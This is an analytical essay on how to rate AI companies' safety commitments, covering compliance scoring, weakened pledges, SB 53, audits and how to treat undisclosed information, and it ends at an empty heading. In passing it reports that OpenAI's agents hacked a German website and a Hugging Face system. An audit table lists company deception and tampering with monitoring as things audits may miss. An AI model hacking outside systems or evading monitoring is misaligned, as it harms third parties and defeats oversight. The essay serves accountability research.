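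The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. Of the eight commitments, companies did worst on the security of model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to run a copy of the model. The average for this commitment is 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results section, both lower than for any other commitment. The two figures differ because the introduction lists Palantir among the companies that scored zero, while the detailed results give it full marks.

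A zero means that Wang and colleagues didn't find enough public evidence, so OpenAI's 83.3% doesn't mean that it kept five out of every six promises. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to say little about security.

The method is also much better at finding kept promises than broken ones. It leaves out journalism and leaks, and it gives credit for a constructive step even if the company also did something that worked against that step. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organizations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

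Some points required no extra work from the companies. The average for watermarking was 92%, partly because companies that don't make audio or images got full credit. Every company got the point for reporting its models' capabilities, which it would presumably do anyway to sell the models. The study is strong evidence that companies rarely document how they meet their commitments, but much weaker evidence about how often they break them.

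Wang and colleagues partly blame the commitments, which often used phrases too vague to test, such as "protecting children." They recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it.

### A strict promise broken and a vague promise kept

Vague policies cause trouble for every method of grading. In an invented example, two companies each release ten models in a year. Company A promises in its policy that outsiders will test every model before release. Outsiders test nine, but A releases the tenth without this testing because a competitor is about to launch. Company B states in its policy that it "may consider" outside testing where appropriate, and outsiders test four of its models. B has not broken its policy, and probably could not, because the wording is so vague.

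For the outcomes, suppose that a tested model has a 1% chance of causing a serious incident and an untested one has a 5% chance. The chances of a year without an incident are then:

$$P_A = 0.99^9 \times 0.95 \approx 0.87 \qquad P_B = 0.99^4 \times 0.95^6 \approx 0.71$$

| What the rater grades | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the written promise | 90% | 10% |
| Compliance with the company's own policy | 90% | 100% |
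| Share of models tested | 90% | 40% |
| Chance of a year without a serious incident | 87% | 71% |

The first row shows roughly what SaferAI's scale would give a detailed commitment and a bare mention. A does better than B on three of the four measures but worse on compliance, where B gets a perfect score because it promised nothing. Compliance is probably the measure most people have in mind when they ask whether a company keeps its promises.

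A rater doesn't see the probabilities in the last row, only what happens in one year. In about 61% of years neither company would have an incident, and a rater who graded only outcomes would call them equal. In about 9% of years only A would have one, and B would look safer.

If outsiders had tested all ten of B's models, B's conduct would score 100% but its written promise would still score 10%, which is the first of SaferAI's two errors. Someone comparing how the companies behaved this year would choose B, but someone predicting how they will respond next year to an awkward test result just before a launch has some reason to prefer A, because A would have to break a public promise to ignore the result.

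A rater should therefore publish grades for policy strength and conduct side by side, with a list of known breaches, and should never use a compliance rate alone. If it needs a single number for the value of a company's promises, it could multiply policy strength by the compliance rate, which gives A 81% and B 10%. Conduct still needs its own grade because this number leaves out the tests B ran without promising them.

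Breaches also differ in severity. Publishing a report a week late and releasing a model that failed its safety tests would each count as one broken promise. The list of breaches should include what was at stake in each case.

### When a company weakens its promise

Company A could easily raise its compliance from 90% to 100% by replacing its policy with B's and testing four models the following year.

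Changes to companies' promises have become a problem for raters. According to the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, four leading companies have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced a commitment to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending on its competitors. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' actions. The reviewers also say that Google DeepMind has effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta has backslid on its own commitments. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

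The companies may still comply fully with their new policies. A rater could respond in at least three ways.

A rater could grade only the text now in force and ignore its history. This is simple and treats every company alike. It also penalizes a company somewhat for weakening a promise, because the weaker text should earn a lower grade. But a company that has just dropped a strong promise would get the same grade as one that never made it, and readers wouldn't learn how long the company's promises last.

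If a company weakens a promise, a grader could hold it to the old version and treat the change as a breach. FLI's panel leans this way, arguing that companies must honor the promise to pause as a unilateral red line. A pledge to pause is most useful when pausing is hardest, so a company that drops the pledge as that moment approaches has removed most of its value. But a permanent penalty for every retreat would encourage companies to promise less. Companies also need room to correct mistakes, and a threshold written in 2023 may make little sense for a model built in 2026.

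People also disagree about whether a company would help by pausing alone. If a careful company stops and a less careful one takes the lead, the world may be no safer. But if every company waits for the others, none will stop, and the reviewers warned of a collective race to the bottom. A rater who marks down pledges for being conditional has taken a side in that disagreement and should say so.

It is better to grade the current text on its merits and grade the revision separately, as part of the company's conduct. The rater would ask whether the company announced the change, what reasons it gave and whether one of its models was already close to the old threshold. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had weakened some commitments without logging or justifying the changes, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell a sensible correction from a retreat. The timing is the most revealing.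 A company that raises a threshold a year before any model comes near it may simply have learned something. When xAI left thresholds out of its final framework a month after releasing a model that exceeded them, it gave outsiders good reason to suspect that the model had prompted the change. A rater should treat a revision like that almost as severely as a breach, unless the company explains it convincingly.

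FLI's results show why the two grades should be separate. The four companies that retreated still received the four highest grades for safety frameworks, from Anthropic's B- to Meta's C-. This is understandable, because the other five companies have weaker frameworks or none at all, but readers can't tell how much the retreats lowered the grades. If Anthropic's retreat lowered its grade in this domain from a B to a B-, then without the retreat its composite score would have been about 2.71 instead of 2.66, and its overall grade would have been a B- instead of a C+. A separate mark for the revision would let readers see the penalty and decide whether they agree with it.

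### What California's law changes

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, gives written policies more weight by requiring large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Large frontier developers are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A company that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties.

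This strengthens the case for grading policy, since a court can now enforce a firm commitment in a framework. It should also make SaferAI's second error less common, because companies have a new reason to keep their promises.

But the law also gives companies a reason to promise less. In the example above, Company A could owe up to $1 million for its one untested model and Company B would owe nothing for its six. A cautious lawyer would advise A to write more like B. SB 53 limits this a little by listing ten subjects that every framework has to address, including the use of outside evaluators, but it mostly leaves companies to decide how much to commit to. Lower marks for phrases like "may consider" are therefore more useful than they were before the law, since a company that uses them makes no promise the state can penalize it for breaking.

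The maximum fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers, so a bad grade that puts off customers or recruits could easily cost more. According to a California Assembly analysis, late amendments reduced the maximum from $10 million.

SB 53 does not stop a company from weakening its framework, but a company that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Raters can use that justification to judge whether the change was a correction or a retreat. The law also seems to let a company change its framework, act under the new version and publish it up to 30 days later. Raters should check whether the company released a model during that gap.

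Raters who give extra credit for legally binding commitments should also check which document the law covers. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. They graded the scaling policy because it was more comprehensive. If SB 53 covers the compliance framework instead, breaking a promise that appears only in the scaling policy may carry no penalty. Raters would have to compare the two texts line by line to find such promises.

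The biggest limit is that somebody has to discover the breach. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify those claims, and that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law's text mostly supports ARI. Companies have to report serious incidents and send the state summaries of some risk assessments, but nobody is required to check whether they follow their frameworks. An earlier draft would have required annual outside audits to check this, according to a California Assembly analysis, but the final version dropped them.

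Raters in California therefore still rely on much the same evidence of conduct as before, plus what companies disclose under the law and what comes out in court. Illinois has gone further by requiring independent audits in SB 315, according to FLI. If the auditors' findings become public, raters will be able to check more of what companies do against what they wrote.

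## Public evidence and evidence supplied by the company

Raters rarely see a company's practice for themselves and usually rely on evidence the company supplies. For each piece of evidence, a rater should ask who decides whether it becomes public and who can check it. A company has full control of its system cards, for example, but anyone can compare them with the product. It has much less control over what an employee tells a reporter, but readers usually can't check that.

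| Evidence | Who controls it | Who can check it | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company publications | The company | Anyone can check the wording, but few can check the facts | What the company claims and promises | The company can leave out bad results |
| Journalism and litigation | Reporters, their sources, lawyers and courts | Opposing lawyers and judges; readers only in part | Conduct the company wanted to hide | Allegations may be false, and famous companies get more attention |
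| Outside tests | The tester once a model is public; often the company before that | Other testers with the same access | How a model behaves | Testers may need the company's money or its permission to publish |
| Survey answers | The company, though the rater picks the questions | Mostly the company's own staff | Practices the company never wrote up | The company can describe itself too kindly |
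| Confidential documents | The company | Only people the company lets in | How the company reached a decision | The company picks the documents, and readers have to trust the rater |
| Audits | The auditor, within agreed limits | Other auditors, or a regulator | Whether a claim matches the company's records | The scope may be narrow, and the auditor may want repeat business |

Journalism is often the only source for facts that a company would rather keep quiet. In September 2026, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hacked into a German website in May and used it as a message board. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI officials had known for weeks without disclosing it. The incident preceded FLI's cut-off date of June 3, but it couldn't affect OpenAI's grade because nobody had reported it yet. OpenAI's executives may not have known about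 it in June, so even an honest survey answer could have missed it.

Lawsuits can make internal documents public, but they begin with one side's allegations. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action that accuses OpenAI of breaking a computer crime law through the attack on Hugging Face. The article also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the attack. The newspaper had seen company emails. A rater should give emails like these more weight than the complaint because they predate the attack and so weren't written to assign blame for it.

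Anyone can test a model that is already on sale, as FAR.AI does for its leaderboard, but outside testers need the company's cooperation to test one before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that testers need its approval to publish results from pre-release tests, and that it has the final say on what its system cards include about those tests. Google DeepMind also has the final say and publishes its own summary. A test result in a system card is therefore partly a company publication. The result is better evidence when the tester publishes separately, as METR did after one of its evaluations of an OpenAI model. METR said that OpenAI's review had not led it to change its conclusions.

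A rater should also know whether a developer pays its testers, though payment doesn't make a test worthless. In the same survey, OpenAI listed the American and British government testing institutes and METR as having no financial ties to it. It listed three other testers, Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio, only as having no governance ties, which implies that it has some financial relationship with them. Google DeepMind pays its testers and says the payments don't depend on what they conclude.

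### Using only public information

SaferAI and AI Lab Watch avoid the problem of private evidence by using only public information. The main advantage is that anyone can repeat the work. If Meta thinks SaferAI has misread its framework, both sides can point to the same sentence. A rater that doesn't need access can also publish a harsh grade without fear of losing it, whereas one that depends on interviews may worry that the company will refuse the next one. A company that wants credit also has to publish its evidence, which helps everyone else.

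Rating companies only on public evidence leaves their inner workings hidden and favors companies that publish a lot. Suppose company A follows 60% of the practices on a rater's list and publicly documents 90% of those, while company B follows 90% and documents half of those. If the rater gives no credit for undocumented practices, A scores 54% and B scores 45%, even though B follows 1.5 times as many practices as A.

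A survey could correct this. If B used it to describe 80% of its practices, B's score would rise to 72%. But A could also reach 72% by claiming practices it doesn't follow, and the rater couldn't tell the two companies apart. Using company-supplied evidence therefore makes ratings fairer to honest companies that publish little, but also makes it easier for dishonest companies to manipulate their ratings.

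Publishing companies' answers makes false ones easier to detect, because an employee who knows that an answer is false can contradict it, and a reporter can ask about it. However, companies won't reveal anything sensitive in answers that will be published.

### FLI's survey

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) takes this approach. It emails companies a survey and tells them not to include anything confidential. It shows the answers to its reviewers and then publishes them in full. FLI counts 35 questions in the survey, but the published form lists 34: sixteen on whistleblowing, six on outside testing before release, three on internal deployment, and nine on safety practices, frameworks and teams. Most are multiple choice with room for an explanation, and companies can skip any of them.

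Five of the nine companies replied to the survey in 2026: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, and xAI failed to reply for the first time since the first edition. Google DeepMind and Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing section, almost half the survey, saying that nothing had changed since the previous year.

The survey turns up facts that a search of public documents could easily miss. Meta said it has a whistleblowing policy available to all staff but not to the public. OpenAI explained that METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly, partly for lack of capacity, so a reviewer shouldn't blame OpenAI for the missing evaluation.

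Answers that make a company look bad are the most believable. Z.ai said it had commissioned no independent testing of its model before release, and it had no obvious reason to invent that. Companies' assessments of themselves deserve much less trust. When FLI asked companies how far they had put their safety frameworks into practice, Google DeepMind chose "fully implemented", Anthropic and Meta chose "substantially implemented", and OpenAI said only that implementation was in progress. OpenAI may be behind the others, or it may have judged itself more strictly. FLI also asked companies that chose "substantially implemented" which parts were still missing, but neither Anthropic nor Meta named any in its published answer.

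Multiple-choice answers can also hide important details. Google DeepMind chose the option that said its documentation described every change it had made to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests. In its explanation, however, it wrote that the model card didn't mention these changes and pointed instead to a fuller report on the previous model. A reviewer who looked only at the chosen option would give Google DeepMind too much credit. FLI's table also prints this answer, including the references to Google's models, in OpenAI's column, presumably by mistake. Readers can catch errors like these only because FLI publishes the answers.

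FLI's decision to count survey participation as an indicator is more debatable. One argument for it is that a company that answers outsiders' questions is more accountable than one that ignores them. But a company that replies may benefit twice, because its answers also serve as evidence for other indicators. A company might also decline because it objects to FLI's political campaigns, and its refusal would then be weak evidence of how it tests its models.

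The indicator is one of ten in the information sharing domain, which makes up a sixth of the composite score. If reviewers weighted the ten equally and gave an A (4.0) for replying and an F (0) for not replying, the difference in the composite would be:

$$\frac{1}{6} \times \frac{1}{10} \times (4.0 - 0) \approx 0.067$$

Sending in the form might add only about 0.067 to a company's composite score, but several companies are close to a grade boundary or to each other. xAI's composite was 0.65, an F, and the extra 0.067 would have taken it past 0.7, the value of a D-. Z.ai, which replied, finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which didn't. The actual effect depends on how much weight reviewers gave the indicator for replying. FLI could avoid the problem by listing who replied next to the grades and giving credit only for what the answers contain.

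### The Transparency Index's three methods

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has changed its rules on evidence twice, which provides a rough test of how much those rules matter. In 2023 the researchers searched public sources themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports on the 100 indicators, then published the reports. In 2025 they asked for reports again, but many companies refused. Seven of the thirteen scored companies submitted one, and the researchers gathered information on the other six themselves. They used an AI agent to look for anything they had overlooked.

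| Edition | Source of evidence | Average score | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | The researchers' own search | 37 | |
| May 2024 | Reports by companies | 58 | Some of the companies |
| December 2025 | Reports by seven companies; the researchers' search for six | 41 | Some of the companies, and many indicators |

The new rule probably explains most of the 21-point rise in 2024. According to Stanford CRFM, the indicators didn't change until 2025, so easier questions can't be the reason. According to the 2024 edition, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. If all of these disclosures earned a point, they would account for about four fifths of the rise, but some may not have. The rest could come from new companies in the index, real changes since 2023, or public information that the first search missed.

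The 17-point fall in 2025 is harder to explain. Four companies were new to the index, and all of them scored poorly: DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without them, the average for the nine returning companies would be:

$$\frac{13 \times 41 - (32 + 26 + 14 + 14)}{9} \approx 50$$

The newcomers therefore account for about nine of the 17 points, if the returning companies were typical of the 2024 group. That leaves about eight points to be explained by harder questions, real declines in openness and the change in evidence.

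Only two of the nine returning companies, Anthropic and Mistral, went from writing their own reports to having the researchers write them. Mistral's score fell by 37 points and Anthropic's by fewer than ten. Even if this change caused all of both declines, it would have lowered the average for the nine by only about five points. The true effect is probably much smaller, because both companies also faced the harder questions. Meta's score fell by 29 points even though it still submitted its own report.

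The four newcomers complicate this estimate because none of them submitted a report, so their low scores may also come partly from the evidence rule. Nobody knows what xAI would have scored if it had cooperated. The researchers could measure how much reports affect scores by scoring a few companies twice, once from a public search and once after reading the company's report, and publishing both scores.

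A company can refuse to submit a report and still score well. Among the six companies rated in all three editions, Anthropic, which did not submit a report, rose from fifth place in 2023 to second in 2025, ahead of OpenAI and Meta, which did. A company that already publishes a lot can do well without helping the rater, and this is also the main complaint about using only public evidence.

### What an audit would add

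An auditor could compare a company's claims with its records, which a rater can't do using only a survey or the company's report. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Usually a few weeks with one system and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documentation | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
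| 2: moderate | Months, with internal records and staff interviews | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of good test results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years, with full access to models and the right to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
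| 4: very high | Constant verification, including hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Completely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

Google DeepMind claims to have fully implemented its framework. A level 1 auditor would mostly take the company's word for it, while a level 2 auditor could rerun some of its safety tests and read the records of its release decisions. A level 2 audit might still miss a model the company had hidden, but it would be far better evidence than a survey answer.

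Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they judged level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. Level 1 audits of all nine companies in FLI's index would require the companies' agreement and, by cost estimates that Brundage and colleagues call very uncertain, would cost between $2.7 million and $5.4 million per edition, even if each audit covered only one system.

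Some of the co-authors work for organizations that might do this auditing, including Apollo Research and METR, so they have a professional interest in the idea. But to keep auditors from favoring the companies they audit, the proposal would require them to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. From level 3 upwards, the company under audit could not fund the audit.

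### The White House accord

Audits became a more immediate prospect on September 29, 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models for dangerous abilities and behavior, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess them, and make an independent board committee responsible for receiving the reports and making sure problems get fixed.

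The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding, but Duball notes that the White House announced no way to enforce it. The text does leave room for a later law: "it may make sense to codify these steps" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the companies each agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31 and to aim for a board committee meeting on compliance by January 31, 2027. There is no deadline for finishing an audit. The cut-off date for FLI's next winter edition will probably fall before any auditor has finished, so that edition could report the promise to hire auditors but none of their findings. A level 2 audit takes months, so the summer edition is probably the earliest that could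 use one.

Even then, raters will learn little unless the companies publish the results. None of the four layers that Mascellino describes includes publication, and the auditors report to the board. If the findings stay with the board, a rater can record only that a company hired an auditor. All six companies could earn that point by December 31, whether their auditors spend three weeks on one model or a year examining the whole company.

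If a company published the auditor's findings, a rater could see whether it had followed its own release rules, whether its public test results were typical of its internal ones, and whether it had fixed the problems the auditor found. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the board and publishing a redacted version with the scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning. This seems a fair compromise, since a complete report might show thieves how to steal a model. For raters, the scope and level of assurance matter almost as much as the conclusions, because a report of no problems is weak evidence if the auditor examined very little.

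Published audits would also make the evidence more uneven. Of the nine companies FLI grades, the accord covers Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It doesn't cover Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral or Z.ai, and the first three didn't answer FLI's survey. Raters would have facts from audits for some companies and little more than public documents for others. They should state which kind of evidence supports each grade.

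### What governments know and the public doesn't

Governments already receive some of the evidence that raters lack. The incident reports and risk summaries that SB 53 requires, for example, are exempt from California's public records law. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House task force on AI has also told companies to report incidents.

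Governments also test models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the US government signed agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The results may never reach the public. OpenAI told FLI that some evaluators prefer to keep their full findings private, citing some American and British government testing as examples.

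The White House isn't releasing its framework for evaluating frontier AI either, according to *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. Without the framework, a rater can't tell how demanding a standard a model met when it passed the government's review.

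A rater can give a company some credit for letting the government test its models, but shouldn't assume that the models did well. xAI agreed to government testing in the same spring that it ignored FLI's survey, so officials may now know much more about its models than FLI's reviewers do. Raters could ask each company to let the government release a summary of the test findings, and could publish each company's answer.

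## What silence counts for

A rater that finds no whistleblowing policy for a company can't tell from outside which of four explanations is true. The company may have no policy, it may keep its policy private, as Meta does, or it may be willing to publish its policy but not have been asked. The question may also not apply to the company, just as protecting model weights from theft doesn't apply to a company that releases them publicly. The Future of Life Institute says it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

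How a rater should treat a developer's silence about a practice depends on the reason for it. A zero is right only if the developer doesn't have the practice. A secret practice deserves some credit, if it exists. If nobody asked the developer, the rater should ask, and if the criterion doesn't apply, the rater should leave it out of the calculation.

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) try harder than most to distinguish these cases. Their *2025 AI Agent Index* describes, without grading, 30 AI agents, which are products such as Claude Code that carry out tasks with little supervision. For each agent, the team filled in 45 fields, from price to safety testing. They wrote "None found" where they found no public information, "None" where they had confirmed that something didn't exist, and "Not applicable" where the field made no sense for that agent. While still working, they could also write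 "UNSURE" if the information might exist somewhere.

The team found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Of those gaps, 135 were among the 240 safety fields, so 56% of the safety fields were empty, compared with about 8% of the others. The same companies documented most other things about their products, so a poor search or a general reluctance to document probably doesn't explain the difference.

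It still isn't clear whether the companies ran no safety tests or ran them and didn't disclose them. The University of Cambridge's public summary, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, describes developers as "withholding evidence of the safety practices". "None found" doesn't support that claim, because a company that never ran a test has no evidence to withhold. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments, so asking them didn't settle much.

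Counting the filled fields would measure only openness, because a field can contain unfavorable information. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, but one of those fields records its part in a cyber espionage campaign.

### Four rules for a missing answer

Most ratings require a number, so the rater has to decide how to score a criterion on which a company discloses nothing. Suppose a rater scores two companies on ten equally weighted criteria. Company A discloses its practice on four of them, with an average score of 60%, and discloses nothing on the other six. Company B discloses its practice on all ten and averages 50%.

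| Rule for missing answers | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Score them zero | 24% | 50% |
| Leave them out and average the rest | 60% | 50% |
| Estimate them from similar companies, here 30% | 42% | 50% |
| Report the range of possible scores | 24% to 84% | 50% |

A wins if the rater leaves the gaps out and loses if the rater scores them zero or uses the estimate. If a company discloses a share $d$ of the criteria and averages $m$ on them, its true score $S$ lies in this range:

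$$dm \le S \le dm + (1 - d)$$

The range is $1 - d$ wide, which is the share that the company didn't disclose. For A, the width is 60 points, however good its four disclosed practices are.

Leaving gaps out of the average rewards companies for hiding their weaknesses. If A revealed a fifth practice that scored 50%, its average would fall from 60% to 58%. If its four disclosed practices had scored 90%, 70%, 50% and 30%, it could have disclosed only the first and scored 90%. The rule is fair only when a gap has nothing to do with how good the practice is, as when a criterion doesn't apply.

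The compromise of estimating from similar companies has two problems. Companies are more likely to disclose a practice when it makes them look good, so the 30% in the table would be too generous to A. A would also get a quarter or more of its score from what other companies do, which is hard to justify in a rating meant to hold A responsible for its own conduct.

A range is the most honest answer, but it often can't rank companies, because B might be better or worse than A. Under the zero rule, disclosure never lowers a company's score, and revealing the fifth practice would raise A from 24% to 29%. The zero-rule score is also easy to interpret because it is the bottom of the range. A rater who wants a single number could publish 24% as the minimum that the public evidence supports, which is easier to defend than presenting it as A's true score.

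### The economic case for zero

Economists have a stronger argument for scoring silence as zero, which is that a silent company probably has something to hide. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. Suppose ten companies have tested their models and scored 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. If none of them published, readers would assume that each had scored the average, 55. The five companies with 60 or more would do better by publishing, so they would publish. Readers would then know that the silent companies had scored 50 or less, with an average of 30, so those with 40 and 50 would publish too. The average of the rest would now be 20, so the company with 30 would publish, followed by the one with 20. Only the company with 10 would have no reason to publish, and readers could infer from its silence that it had the lowest score.

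The argument works if publishing takes little money or effort, companies can stay silent but can't lie, and readers know that every company has a result and assume the worst about any that stays silent. AI companies and their readers meet these conditions only some of the time.

Readers can check the wording of a published policy, but they often can't check a company's claim about a private one. Mistral says it has a formal whistleblowing policy and an anonymous reporting channel, but FLI found no public version of the policy and gave Mistral 2 out of 10 for anonymous reporting. Full credit would have been a mistake, since any company could then earn it with one sentence that nobody can check.

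**Does the company have anything to disclose?** Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers keep back information that would change their company's share price but not its future earnings. One answer is that investors can't be sure the managers have the information. In the example above, suppose that each company has a 50% chance of never having run the test, and that untested models are as good on average as tested ones. A company with a bad result can now hide among those with no result. Companies that scored 40 or less would keep quiet, and the average quality of the silent group would be:

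$$\frac{0.5 \times 550 + 0.5 \times (10 + 20 + 30 + 40)}{0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 4} \approx 46$$

The 550 is the sum of all ten scores. A company's silence now suggests that its model is a little below average, rather than the worst. Even if only one company in ten had no result, the silent companies' scores would average about 29, nearly three times the 10 in the original argument.

A company may say nothing about a test because it never ran it. That is a good reason not to score silence as a bad result, but a much weaker reason not to score it as a missing practice, because a company that never ran the test fails a criterion that asks whether it did. Companies also know whether they have a whistleblowing policy, but they may not know that a rater cares about some detail of it. Silence is therefore stronger evidence after a direct question than in a document written for another purpose.

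In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested whether people distrust silence, using an experimental game in which a sender could reveal private information to a receiver or withhold it. Players also reported what they believed the other side would do. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average they judged this correctly. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

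If readers of a safety rating behave like those receivers, the chain of disclosures stops early. In the ten-company example, readers who always assume a silent company is average would score it 55. The five companies below 55 would keep quiet, and readers would overrate them by 25 points on average. Readers rarely get feedback that might correct this, since they may never learn what a silent company was hiding.

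The experiment therefore weakens the prediction that companies will disclose on their own. It also gives a rater more reason to score silence as zero, since many readers are not suspicious of silence themselves.

Disclosure sometimes harms the company that makes it. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) offers a theory of why managers reveal some of what they know and withhold the rest. In the ten-company example, suppose that publishing harms a company as much as losing 25 points. Every company with 50 points or less would then stay silent. These companies would make up half the industry and average 30 points.

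The protection of model weights is the clearest case in AI. A detailed account of a company's defenses would help attackers, so a careful company may say less than a careless one. FLI left this subject out, which avoids penalizing companies for caution but also gives them no credit for good security. AI Lab Watch included it and gave no credit for work that stays private.

Raters would do better to ask for something that a company can safely reveal. FLI's reviewers credited Google DeepMind for tying its protections to a set of security levels from the research organization RAND, which lets outsiders see how strong the protections should be without learning how they work. A certificate from an outside auditor can serve a similar purpose. Staufer and colleagues found no safety framework for ten of the 30 agents they studied, but only five lacked documented compliance with general standards,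 such as SOC 2 for data security. Companies evidently can disclose something about security when business customers expect it. However, these certificates cover ordinary information security and may not show whether a company could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

### Zeros in practice

Stelling and colleagues apply the zero rule to anything a framework doesn't mention. For example, seven of the twelve companies got 0% for involving internal auditors. Six of the twelve frameworks came from companies that were publicly listed or owned by a listed company, so at least one of those zeros went to such a company. Large listed companies normally have internal auditors. The zero is fair for a framework that gives auditors no role, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the company has no internal auditors.

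A criterion mentioned with almost no detail scores 10%. A framework that mentioned all 65 criteria this briefly would therefore score 10% overall, ahead of Cohere's 8% and level with Naver. A company could write one in an afternoon. The step from 0% to 10% is useful for distinguishing awareness from silence, but it probably gives awareness too much credit.

SaferAI also has a criterion for how well a framework explains leaving out certain risks, which helps separate "does not apply" from silence. Cohere rejects radiological and nuclear risks, and the risk of models copying themselves, because it considers the research on them immature. Yet only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% on this criterion. SaferAI may well be right that Cohere's reasons are weak, but if giving reasons raises a company's score no more than a passing mention would, the company has little incentive to give them.

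In its scores for whistleblowing policies, FLI enters a 0 for any item on which it has no information. A 0 can also mean that FLI read the policy and found it lacking, and readers can't tell from the table which it means. All nine companies scored 0 on five of the 29 items. One of the five is a policy on how long to keep records of reports and investigations, and it's hard to believe that a company of Google's size has none.

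Those five items make up about 19% of the total score. Google averaged 5.6, so if it follows all five practices without saying so, its score should be about 7.5. Every company has these zeros, so they don't help distinguish one company from another, but they may make the whole industry look worse than it is. FLI could print a dash where it has no information, still count the dash as zero, and show the higher possible score next to the lower one.

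### When no news may be good news

Silence about a good practice counts against a company, but a lack of reports about a bad event could count in its favor. FLI's reviewers disagreed about how to interpret missing information when they graded governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found "not much to evaluate", while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there.

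How much the missing reports are worth depends on whether anyone would have heard. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a company has retaliated against an employee. If the press watches the company closely, perhaps 60% of such cases become public. If it doesn't, perhaps 10% do. After a period with no reports, the chances that the company has retaliated are:

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.4}{0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7} \approx 15\% \qquad \frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7} \approx 28\%$$

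The lack of reports halves the estimated risk at the closely watched company and barely changes it at the other. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that a clean record should earn a company substantial credit only where employees can talk to reporters and reporters are paying attention. A rater could roughly estimate how likely problems are to be reported from how often other kinds of bad news about the company come out.

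All three companies got an F for governance. Alibaba Cloud got a D-, even though the reviewers cited a documented case of retaliation against a sexual assault whistleblower. This is most likely because Alibaba has a public code of ethics with some protection for employees who report misconduct, so the reviewers had at least that to grade. The higher grade does not mean that Alibaba treats whistleblowers better than Mistral does.

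### Companies with no framework at all

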